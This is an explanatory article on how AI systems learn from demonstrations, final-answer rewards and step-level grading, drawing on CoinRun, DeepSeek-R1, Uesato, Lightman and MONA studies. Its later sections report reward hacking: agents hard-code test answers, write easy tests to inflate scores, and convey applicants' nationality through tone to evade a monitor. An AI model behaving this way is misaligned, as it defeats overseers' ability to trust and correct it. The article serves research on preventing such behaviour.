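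An agent that isn't pursuing coins will still collect many of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got 59.13% of the moved coins, and a simple baseline agent got 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An experimenter who saw the standard agent collect more than half of the coins might easily conclude that it was pursuing them.

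The same paper describes a different agent that continued to learn, without reward, on levels with moved coins. In at least one level, it went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. Changing the original training can also work. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere.

Trainers don't always know in advance what they need to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to choose training levels automatically, by looking for those with the most regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score:

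regret = best possible score − agent's score

If an agent runs past a coin worth 1, its regret is 1, so the method gives it more levels of that kind. If the coin is impossible to reach, the best possible score is 0, so the regret is also 0. A method that chose levels with low scores could waste training on impossible ones, and the paper shows that such a method can leave the agent with the wrong goal. Choosing levels by regret reduced the problem, but it requires some levels in which the coin is away from the end of the level.

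### How far the comparison with animals holds

Torresan and Baltieri match behavioural cloning with imitation in animals and suggest inverse reinforcement learning as a computational account of emulation. They cite Horner and Whiten's puzzle-box study as evidence that animals emulate when they can see what an action causes, and argue that ordinary cloning lacks this kind of causal information. They also propose testing artificial agents on tasks such as the floating peanut, but report no experiments of their own.

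In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) built simple computer worlds for testing AI, based on the developmental psychology of Tomasello and Jerome Bruner. In one experiment, they recreated a study of whether a learner can swap roles with its partner. They hoped to help AI researchers study social learning, and did not claim that current systems learn as children do.

The comparison is most useful for designing and interpreting experiments. An agent that reaches a coin or a chimpanzee that gets food from a box could have learned to do so in several ways. To narrow these down, the experimenter has to change the coin's position or the box's walls. Both kinds of experiment also need a baseline. Most apes opened the swinging door in Tennie and colleagues' experiment without seeing a demonstration, just as an agent can pick up coins without looking for them.

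The categories themselves match less well:

| Machine method | Closest kind of animal learning | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Imitation | The machine usually receives the demonstrator's actions in a form it can reproduce |
| Learning from video | Imitation or object movement re-enactment, depending on the method | The machine may not know how its own body corresponds to the demonstrator's |
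| Inverse reinforcement learning | Goal emulation | The machine usually adopts the inferred reward as its own |

A system trained by behavioral cloning on recorded joint angles doesn't have to translate a movement it sees into one of its own, as an ape must, so accurate cloning is a much smaller achievement than accurate imitation by an ape. Inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to only one kind of emulation, in which the learner infers the demonstrator's goal. The young chimpanzee in Tomasello's log example emulates without needing to infer a goal.

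A more serious difference is that an ape has its own aims. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees wanted the food, so they had a reason to drop a step when they could see that it didn't help. A clone has no such reason, because its trainers count any departure from the demonstration as an error. If a clone keeps poking the top of a clear box, it does so because of what its training rewarded, and the behavior is little evidence of whether it has learned that the poke is useless. Psychologists find the same behavior puzzling in a child because the child has chosen it.

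Trainers choose the objective used in training, but what a model learns to pursue also depends on which situations they include. CoinRun's trainers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but it learned to head for the end of the level.

People can also choose whom to copy. Taylor-Davies and colleagues asked 150 adults to collect coloured gems in a computer game after watching simulated players with different preferences. When participants couldn't see where the gems were, 87.5% followed the path of the player whose preferences matched their own. When all the gems were new and of unknown value, about 69% still did so in one level and about 76% in the next. Some participants said they had chosen at random, so these figures may understate how selective people are when they try. A basic clone copies all the demonstrators in its recordings alike, unless its trainers have removed or labelled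 the bad ones.

The amount of evidence also differs. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees saw three demonstrations before their first try, while a model may learn from millions. A large and varied set of recordings can settle questions that three demonstrations leave open, for example by including cars with broken brake lights. But variety matters more than quantity. The standard agent in the 2023 CoinRun paper trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, but none of those levels separated getting the coin from reaching the end.

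The chimpanzees already knew a lot about sticks, holes and food, so they didn't learn from the three demonstrations alone. Large pretrained models now also bring a lot of knowledge to a new task, so in this respect they are more like the chimpanzees than the clones of 2019 were. Guo and colleagues report that the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded 99.6% of the time on selected simulated robot tasks after they changed only its prompt. They also found that such a model can improve without retraining when they add a human operator's corrections to its prompt. A model that learns this way might be copying the corrections or working out what the operator wants, and we can't tell which from its success rate alone.

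## Training language models on worked solutions, final answers or graded steps

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check whether its steps are sound as well as whether its answers are right. They can also test whether its skill transfers to new kinds of problem. A training method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### A wrong step and a right answer

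Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from a model they trained. A man called Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? Slightly shortened, the model's solution was:

1. He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day.
2. "There are 2 days in a day", so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks every two days.
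3. The answer is 12.

The answer is correct, but the second step is partly nonsense.

To train a model by imitation, trainers give it a correct solution, often written by a person, and make the model more likely to produce each word of that solution. This is behavioural cloning applied to text, which AI researchers call supervised fine-tuning.

To reward answers, trainers let the model try the problem many times and have a program compare each final number with 12. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each attempt's reward is compared with the others in its group:

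A_i = (r_i − mean of r) ÷ (standard deviation of r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i. Training makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose four of the model's 16 attempts get the right answer and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. Each right attempt then has an A_i of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Every word in an attempt gets that attempt's A_i, so "2 days in a day" gets +1.73 as well.

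In step-level grading, each step gets its own score. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, then counted the steps before it as correct and the rest as incorrect. By that rule, Tyrion's first step is correct and the other two are incorrect, even though the last one states the right answer.

| Part of the solution | Imitating a correct written solution | Rewarding the answer | Grading each step |
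|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| "2 days in a day" | Less likely | More likely | Less likely |
| The answer is 12 | More likely | More likely | Less likely after this mistake |

A written solution shows the order of the steps, but it is also partly a finished product, because people usually leave out their false starts, their checks and anything they never put into words. A model that imitates it learns to write a solution straight through, which may not be how anyone found it. The model is a little like the players who saw finished fishing nets but not the order of the knots. DeepSeek's researchers add that copying human solutions could keep a model from finding better methods that people don't use.

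### Changed rules and unfamiliar pictures

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training by imitation or training with rewards for correct answers transfers better when a task changes. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images.

In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Other tests used red cards after training on black ones, and cities around the world after training in New York.

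Both methods started from the same model, which already had some imitation training. One copy then got more imitation training, while the other was trained with rewards for its final answers, using the same amount of computing power.

| Change in the task | Before | After more imitation | After answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
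| Type of direction, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Type of direction, streets shown as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The figures for changed directions are shares of correct moves, and the card figures are shares of problems solved.

More imitation made the model worse at every changed task. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is to be expected of a copied policy when the rules change, because a model that has practised writing "northeast" may keep writing it. Rewarding correct answers helped every time, but with new card values the model still failed about 85% of the problems. The figures for new cities exactly match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18, so that test may have been small.

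The answer-rewarded model could also use feedback from a checking program to revise wrong answers. This advantage has little to do with copying. When the researchers allowed only one check, training improved the model's score with the new card values by 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 points for ten checks. Some of the better transfer therefore came from feedback and the chance to revise.

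Answer rewards could not replace imitation either. When the researchers skipped the initial imitation stage on the card task, every run failed, because the model rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to reward. When they started from a model that had imitated too much, answer rewards could not restore its performance under the new rule. On the original picture-card task, imitation failed to match answer rewards, even after ten more runs with different settings. Imitation may have transferred poorly there partly because the model never learned the original task well.

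Later work qualifies the contrast between reinforcement learning that generalizes and imitation that doesn't. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that small models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions sometimes match or beat models trained by reinforcement learning. It still treats weaker transfer as a problem for imitation, and proposes filtering the training examples to reduce it. If better examples narrow the gap, some of imitation's weakness comes from the examples used in training.

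Models trained by imitation may also learn the structure of good reasoning without learning to reason correctly. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models on 10,000 chess analyses generated from a chess engine's output. Each analysis compared three moves, estimated the chance of winning after each, and chose one. After training, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, chose the move it had given the highest chance of winning in 96% of positions. But it found the best move in only 21%, and its estimates were off by an average of 31 percentage points.

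This doesn't show which parts of a copied solution matter most. Researchers could test that by training one model on well-organised solutions with wrong arithmetic and another on correct calculations in a scrambled order. Kim and colleagues did neither, because they used imitation only to get the reasoning into a form that a program could check.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned from answers

DeepSeek's researchers tried leaving out the imitation stage. They took a language model that had learned to predict text but had not been trained further on human solutions, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. A program rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. The program checked final answers in mathematics against known ones and ran tests on code.

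During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer from several attempts raised this to 86.7%. Its responses also grew longer, and it began checking its work and trying alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly started using "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. The reinforcement learning stage included no demonstrations of this behavior, though the model may have seen similar reasoning in the text it first learned from.

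Chu and colleagues, whose runs without imitation all failed, attribute the difference to the starting model. If a model can already follow instructions and sometimes solve the problem, answer rewards can reinforce its correct solutions.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers therefore brought imitation back. They started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with more imitation. They also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language:

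language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words

This reward concerns how the model writes its reasoning, so DeepSeek-R1 did not learn from outcomes alone. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

The researchers decided against using learned graders for reasoning problems. A learned grader is a neural network trained to predict whether an answer or a step is good. They had found that models learned to exploit such graders during large-scale training, and retraining the graders would have required more computing power and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises two further reasons DeepSeek gave for dropping step graders in particular: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

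Models can learn to exploit answer graders too. DeepSeek used learned graders for qualities such as helpfulness, which a simple program can't measure, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns that a model trained directly on a step grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's flaws without reasoning any better.

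DeepSeek-R1 shows that answer rewards can produce a large improvement without step grades. The paper doesn't include a run of the same size that used reliable step grades, so it doesn't show that answer rewards work better. The AIME scores also don't measure how many of the right answers followed from sound steps.

### Why two early experiments seemed to disagree

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured the correctness of final answers and of reasoning steps separately. They tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Some versions of the model were trained to imitate the written solutions supplied with the problems, which the researchers count as a form of process-based supervision. Other versions started with five worked examples in the prompt and were trained repeatedly on their own solutions that had reached the right answer.

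For each test problem, a model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers chose one by taking the most common answer or using a learned grader. Some graders learned from labels for final answers, and others from people's labels for individual steps. People then checked the steps in the chosen solutions that reached the right answer.

| How the model learned | How researchers chose a solution | Wrong answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
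|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer rewards | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Answer rewards | Grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewards from a grader trained on answers | The same kind of grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Imitation and answer rewards led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but answer rewards led to more faulty steps. Answer rewards also required much less labeling, since each problem needed only a final number instead of a full solution.

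The figures for faulty steps are rough. Human raters checked 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% in the second row is an average. It would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

The researchers found no clear difference between the training methods in how well the models transferred to new problems. When they tested the models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection, every model got between 60% and 70% wrong.

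A 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI seemed to contradict the finding about answers. It also compared graders trained on steps with graders trained on answers, but it used MATH problems and about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. The graders trained on steps did significantly better, and the model using the best of them solved 78% of a representative set of test problems.

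The two results are easier to reconcile when similar comparisons are set side by side. The 2022 finding that imitation and answer rewards gave similar results has no counterpart in the 2023 experiment. The 2022 comparison closest to that experiment is between the two graders for the imitation model. The step-trained grader did slightly better there too, with 14.1% wrong answers against 14.8% for the other.

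Uesato and colleagues also had only 9,856 step labels, about one for every 80 in the later experiment. Their problems may also have been too easy for step labels to help much. In simple arithmetic, a wrong step seldom leads to the right number, so whether the answer is right is already good evidence of whether the steps are. Either difference could explain the larger benefit in 2023, but we can't tell from the two experiments how much each contributed.

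Uesato and colleagues found some evidence that answer labels can substitute for step labels in arithmetic. Their grader, trained on answer labels, agreed with those labels 77% of the time but with people's step labels 85% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the grader than working out the whole answer. This would also explain why rewarding a model with the grader's scores led to far fewer faulty steps than rewarding it for correct answers.

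### Can a final score replace step scores?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, grading each step has less of an advantage over grading only the final answer than it appears to. Step grades seem more informative because they show where a solution went wrong.

In their setting, every step has a reward, and the outcome is the sum of those rewards. The learner gets many recorded attempts but only the total reward for each. It estimates step rewards that add up to those totals, much as someone could work out café prices from enough receipts that list the items but show only the total. It can then use the estimates with any method designed for step-level feedback.

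With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in predicting any new policy's average total is at most a constant times:

H^1.5 × √(C × log(M ÷ δ) ÷ n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, and M is the number of possible reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. The bound halves when n quadruples and almost triples when H doubles.

C measures coverage, or how well the recordings include what the new policy will do. It is the largest ratio, for any action in any situation, of how often the new policy takes that action to how often the recorded policy did.

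Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a left and a right option, and the recorded policy chose at random while the new policy always goes left. At each step, the new policy goes left twice as often as the recorded one did, so C is 2 if the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. But the new policy is 1,024 times as likely to go left ten times in a row, and that ratio doubles with every extra step. Jia and colleagues proved that learning from totals need depend only on the smaller number, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly with the number of steps. Researchers had expected it to depend on the larger one.

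This helps less with language models. A model's situation is everything it has written so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same situation again. In the example, the tenth choice becomes "go left after going left nine times", and C rises to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage has essentially no advantage over whole-attempt coverage in models that write one word or word fragment at a time. This makes the guarantee much weaker, but it isn't an argument for step grading, because the same problem can affect learning from step rewards.

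The theorem also doesn't settle whether the steps are sound. It assumes that the outcome is the sum of the values of all the steps, but checking Tyrion's answer doesn't add up those values. The theorem would apply if every step earned a reward of zero except the last, which would earn 1 for the right answer. But then "2 days in a day" would go unpenalized even with step-level rewards. The theorem is about recovering whatever the trainers decided to reward, so it can't help if that reward doesn't depend on whether the statements are true.

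It also doesn't show that existing training methods use answers efficiently. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step grades probably comes from limitations of those methods. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) give a possible example in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to do its intermediate reasoning in hidden numerical states instead of written words. Trained only on answers, it did no better than a version without reasoning steps. The training signal reached mainly the first hidden step and was much weaker for later ones. Supervision based on written steps improved the results substantially.

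### Step scores that depend on the outcome

Trainers can also produce step scores without asking anyone to judge the steps. They let a model finish the solution many times from a given point and count how often it gets the right answer. Jia and colleagues analysed which scores of this kind are safe to use as rewards. They proved that a step's *advantage* works:

advantage = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

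Scoring each step only by the chance of success after it can lead to a worse policy. Suppose a problem has two routes, and the model whose attempts set the scores picks each half the time. Route A succeeds 90% of the time, and nothing can improve it. Route B succeeds only 10% of the time because the model rarely finds the second step that would guarantee success.

| Total over two steps | Route A | Route B with the best second step |
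|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after each step | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 |
| Advantage of each step | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 |

Route B with its best second step is better than route A, and adding up the advantages favours it. Adding up the chances of success favours route A instead.

These scores are still outcome-based, because they depend on what a step leads to. Tyrion's nonsense didn't stop the model from reaching 12, so the step containing it could get a good score. Uesato and colleagues note the same ambiguity in human grading, since a person scoring a step might judge the step itself or go by the outcome. Outcome-based scores may be hard to avoid for AI agents that act over many steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so graders have to estimate this from later results.

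### Checking claims with a program

A program can check some steps without using a learned grader or the final result. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* distinguishes such a program, which tests a defined property of a step, from a learned grader, which predicts whether the step is right and can be fooled. The difficulty is finding properties that a program can test.

Kim and colleagues found them in chess. After the imitation stage, their models wrote analyses in a fixed format, so a program could pick out each claim. It checked whether a move captured a piece, for example, or how far an estimated chance of winning was from the chess engine's. The models' total reward was:

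reward = format reward + move reward + λ × average score of the claims

Here λ sets how much the claims matter. The average gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model was getting wrong most often. The researchers compared this with training that rewarded only the format and the quality of the chosen move.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in chance of winning | Choice matches own analysis |
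|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then rewards for moves | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then rewards for moves and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then rewards for moves | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then rewards for moves and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

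Rewarding only the moves more than doubled how often the model chose the best move but made its written analysis much worse. In the fifth row, the model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Rewarding the claims too made the analysis more accurate and consistent without lowering the quality of the moves.

The models predictably got better at claims they were rewarded for, so the researchers also asked three other language models to rate the analyses from 1 to 5. They compared model versions that found the best move about equally often. For Qwen3-8B, the analyses scored 3.4 on average with rewards for claims and 2.6 without them. But in this comparison, the version without those rewards had also skipped the imitation stage, so some of the difference may come from the other version's tidier format.

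Kim and colleagues repeated the training on GSM8K with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B.

| Training | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Imitation, then answer rewards | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Imitation, then rewards for answers and calculations | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

In these figures, answer rewards slightly improved the arithmetic in the steps, from 63.8% to 65.8%, although the paper's abstract says they made it worse. The match between the reasoning and the answer did get worse. In both chess and arithmetic, checking the claims made the steps sounder but hardly changed how often the models were right. The researchers trained the models separately for each subject, so they didn't test whether sounder steps help a skill transfer when the rules change.

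In another small-model experiment, step rewards did improve the answers. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with different mixtures of step and answer rewards. A program gave credit for each calculation that matched one in the reference solution.

| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
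| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Step rewards alone beat answer rewards alone by 10 percentage points. A very small model may rarely get a whole problem right at first, so rewarding individual calculations gives it more to learn from. But rewarding steps this way is close to imitation, because a valid calculation that isn't in the reference solution gets no reward. The last calculation usually gives the answer, so the "steps only" reward probably included some credit for the answer.

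The abstract says step rewards also produced more valid steps, but the results suggest otherwise. In a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was logically valid in about 10 cases with step rewards alone, 18 with answer rewards alone, and 27 with a mixture that put 90% of the weight on steps, the best result. The model trained with only step rewards tended to write far too many steps and contradict itself. A program that checks calculations one at a time can miss contradictions between them. The sample is small, but it suggests that grading steps doesn't guarantee sound reasoning overall.

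### Learning to find mistakes from answers alone

A model can also learn to check steps when its only feedback is about final answers. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models as graders. Each grader read a problem and a solution it hadn't written, wrote out its reasoning, labelled every step as right or wrong, and gave a verdict on the final answer. It earned a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of the step labels.

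The researchers then tested the graders on ProcessBench, where a grader has to find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The score, out of 100, combines performance on solutions with and without mistakes.

| Grader | Labels used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before this training | None for grading | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after this training | 3,200 solutions with answer labels | 85.2 |
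| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels from the 2023 dataset | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | None for grading | 79.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None for grading | 87.9 |

The comparison with human step labels doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the models differ in many other ways. The improvement from 60.3 to 85.2 within one model is better evidence. Another method that learns from answer labels scored 26.7 with the non-thinking version of the same model and 3,200 solutions, while Fan and colleagues' method reached 77.7. They attribute the higher score to the grader's written thoughts, which let it work through the solution before giving a verdict.

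This is compatible with the faulty steps of problem solvers rewarded for right answers, because the tasks are different. A grader has to detect mistakes to predict whether an answer is wrong, but a solver isn't penalized for a false statement if it still gets the right answer.

Fan and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much a grader's thoughts must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty − uncertainty from errors − uncertainty left by the steps

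All terms are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The first term on the right is the model's uncertainty about the answer before it starts writing. The second depends on how often its final verdicts are wrong. The third is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after learning which steps were correct.

Suppose the initial uncertainty is 1 bit and 5% of verdicts are wrong, which subtracts about 0.29 bits. If the steps nearly settle whether the answer is right, leaving 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the thoughts must contain at least 0.61 bits about the steps. If the steps leave 0.7 bits, the minimum falls to about 0.01 bits. The method should therefore work best in subjects like mathematics, where correct steps nearly always lead to a correct answer and incorrect ones usually don't.

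The results for AI agents, whose success depends less directly on each step, fit this prediction. The same training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding an agent's first error from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, improved on average but got worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

Answer labels are also a poor guide to harmless-looking mistakes like Tyrion's. A grader that rejected the solution because of "2 days in a day" would lose its reward, since 12 is the right answer. It could label that step as wrong and still accept the answer, but it would earn no extra reward for doing so. To teach a grader to find such mistakes reliably, trainers need a way to judge individual steps.

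## Process-based supervision as a safeguard

A model that reaches the right answer after a nonsensical step about face masks does little harm. An agent that manages money or runs experiments could do much more harm, because it may get good results by interfering with whatever measures them. This is a form of reward hacking. Milder forms are already common, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Agents hard-code solutions to the automated tests that check their work or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes even while referring to instructions that forbid it.

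Supporters of process-based supervision hope to avoid teaching such tricks by rewarding work that looks sensible in advance, whatever it later brings about.

### Judging a plan before seeing the result

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out this case in 2022 for Ought, an organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They begin with tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as predicting the 30-year effects of a vaccine. But results come quickly when the task is to hold a viewer's attention or persuade someone in a short conversation, so AI trained on results may become very good at persuasion long before it is much help with policy.

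Stuhlmüller and Byun then argue that a capable system will eventually game whatever measure its trainers choose. Trainers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward signs that things are going well. A system under enough pressure to score well will end up tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution if that produces those signs more easily than good work does. They think this could lead to an AI takeover.

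Process-based supervision depends on people's ability to judge a plan before anyone carries it out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched a series of similar telescopes succeed. Likewise, someone reviewing the evidence on iron supplements can check whether each study was randomised and whether its participants resembled the person asking, without waiting to see whether the supplements help.

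Process-based supervision requires designers to break a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own, then provide demonstrations or feedback for each piece. Trainers using this approach could teach an AI business adviser to imitate decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor before the results are known. Trainers using outcome-based supervision would instead reward it for profits. Many systems would fall between the two approaches. For example, the adviser could choose among equally sensible decisions by predicting which would earn most.

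Ought acknowledges a strong pressure away from process-based supervision. Trainers can almost always improve a single measure by training the whole system on it, and this approach replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest that a process-based system could resist this pressure if one of its components rejected any change that made the others harder to understand. A reader replied that the system's owners would have little reason to include such a component. The owners might worry that a system nobody understands may fail in unfamiliar conditions, but a competitor's better results could easily outweigh that concern.

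### Why a score for each step is not enough

Grading each step can make a model's answers more accurate, but it does not necessarily stop trainers from rewarding outcomes. If trainers score a step by how often the model goes on to succeed, a step that sets up a successful trick gets a high score.

Incentives to pursue outcomes can also return when people judge each step on its merits, because reinforcement learning normally trains a model to maximise the sum of its rewards. An early step therefore gets credit for the rewards that follow it. A step that looks slightly worse to the grader can still be reinforced if it makes later steps much easier to score well on.

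In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, a Google DeepMind researcher, said that some people originally used "process supervision" for training that cut off rewards from later steps. The term then drifted towards any training with step-level feedback, including training that maximises the sum of rewards across steps.

### How MONA cuts off later rewards

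Lindner and his colleagues gave the stricter method a new name, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe it, training works like this:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. An overseer, which may be a person or another model, scores the step for what it achieves immediately and for how useful it seems for the rest of the task.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely on the basis of that score alone.
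4. The agent takes its next step, whose rewards have no effect on the training of the previous one.

The difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is in what counts towards the training of step i:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_T

MONA: immediate reward_i + approval_i

Here r_i is the reward at step i, and T is the last step. The training is myopic because it optimizes only for the current step. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, as long as the overseer can see their point, because the overseer thinks ahead when giving this non-myopic approval.

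Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, and the tests scored the code. The agent could cheat by writing tests that were correct but very easy, such as tests that checked only what happens with an empty list. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the code.

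Suppose the careful and easy tests produce the scores below. These invented scores use the experiment's weights but omit its small penalties.

| | Careful tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Share of tests the code passes | 60% | 100% |
| Total that trains test-writing in ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.70 | 0.09 + 1.0 = 1.09 |
| Total that trains test-writing in MONA | 0.10 | 0.09 |

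Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests because they lead to a perfect score for the code. MONA favours the careful tests as long as the overseer likes the easy ones slightly less, even if the overseer doesn't know that the agent could use easy tests to cheat.

This is roughly what happened in ten training runs with each method. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced easy tests and code that often didn't solve the problem. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its code did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

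If an overseer rated both kinds of test equally, MONA would not push the agent towards either, and the result would depend on which kind the agent already tended to write. Lindner told Filan that the language model grader probably favoured thorough tests slightly, although its instructions covered only correctness. The team did not try a grader that ignored thoroughness. Both methods used the same grader, so a bias towards thorough tests can't alone explain why only one method led to cheating, but MONA may have needed that bias to work.

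MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which the researchers discouraged by penalising long code. They argue that people can detect such tricks more easily than schemes spread over many steps, because a longer sequence gives the agent more ways to mislead the overseer and can lead to situations that no human understands.

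### Hiding nationality from a monitor

In another of their experiments, an agent had to assess loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the loan, seeing only the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the applications so that an agent would score higher by using nationality. Accepting applicants only if their income exceeded their expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time, while accepting every Welsh applicant and rejecting every English one was always right. An agent that ignored nationality therefore couldn't expect to do better than 70%.

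Over five runs with each method, the MONA agent did about as well as it could without using nationality. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did better, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either agent's summaries. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced the ordinary agent's performance but not the MONA agent's.

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the ratio of debt to income as very low. For an English applicant with identical finances, it warned that she had "very little disposable income". The tone helped the agent make the rewarded decision at the next step, so training reinforced it. Under MONA, the reward for that decision was not credited to the summary.

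The researchers then based the approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, rather than on a grader's view of whether the summary looked good. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, even though training still stopped after one step. Cutting off later rewards is therefore not enough to prevent this if the approval contains the same information.

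Overseers may find it hard to keep outcomes from influencing their approval. An overseer who asks "Would this step help me finish the task?" is fairly safe but may reject good ideas, while asking how useful the step would be to the agent lets more ideas through. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this second approach gets riskier if the overseer relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. If the overseer waits for the actual result and bases approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

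### When the overseer's judgment is learned

The third experiment used a small grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can score twice by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both boxes in.

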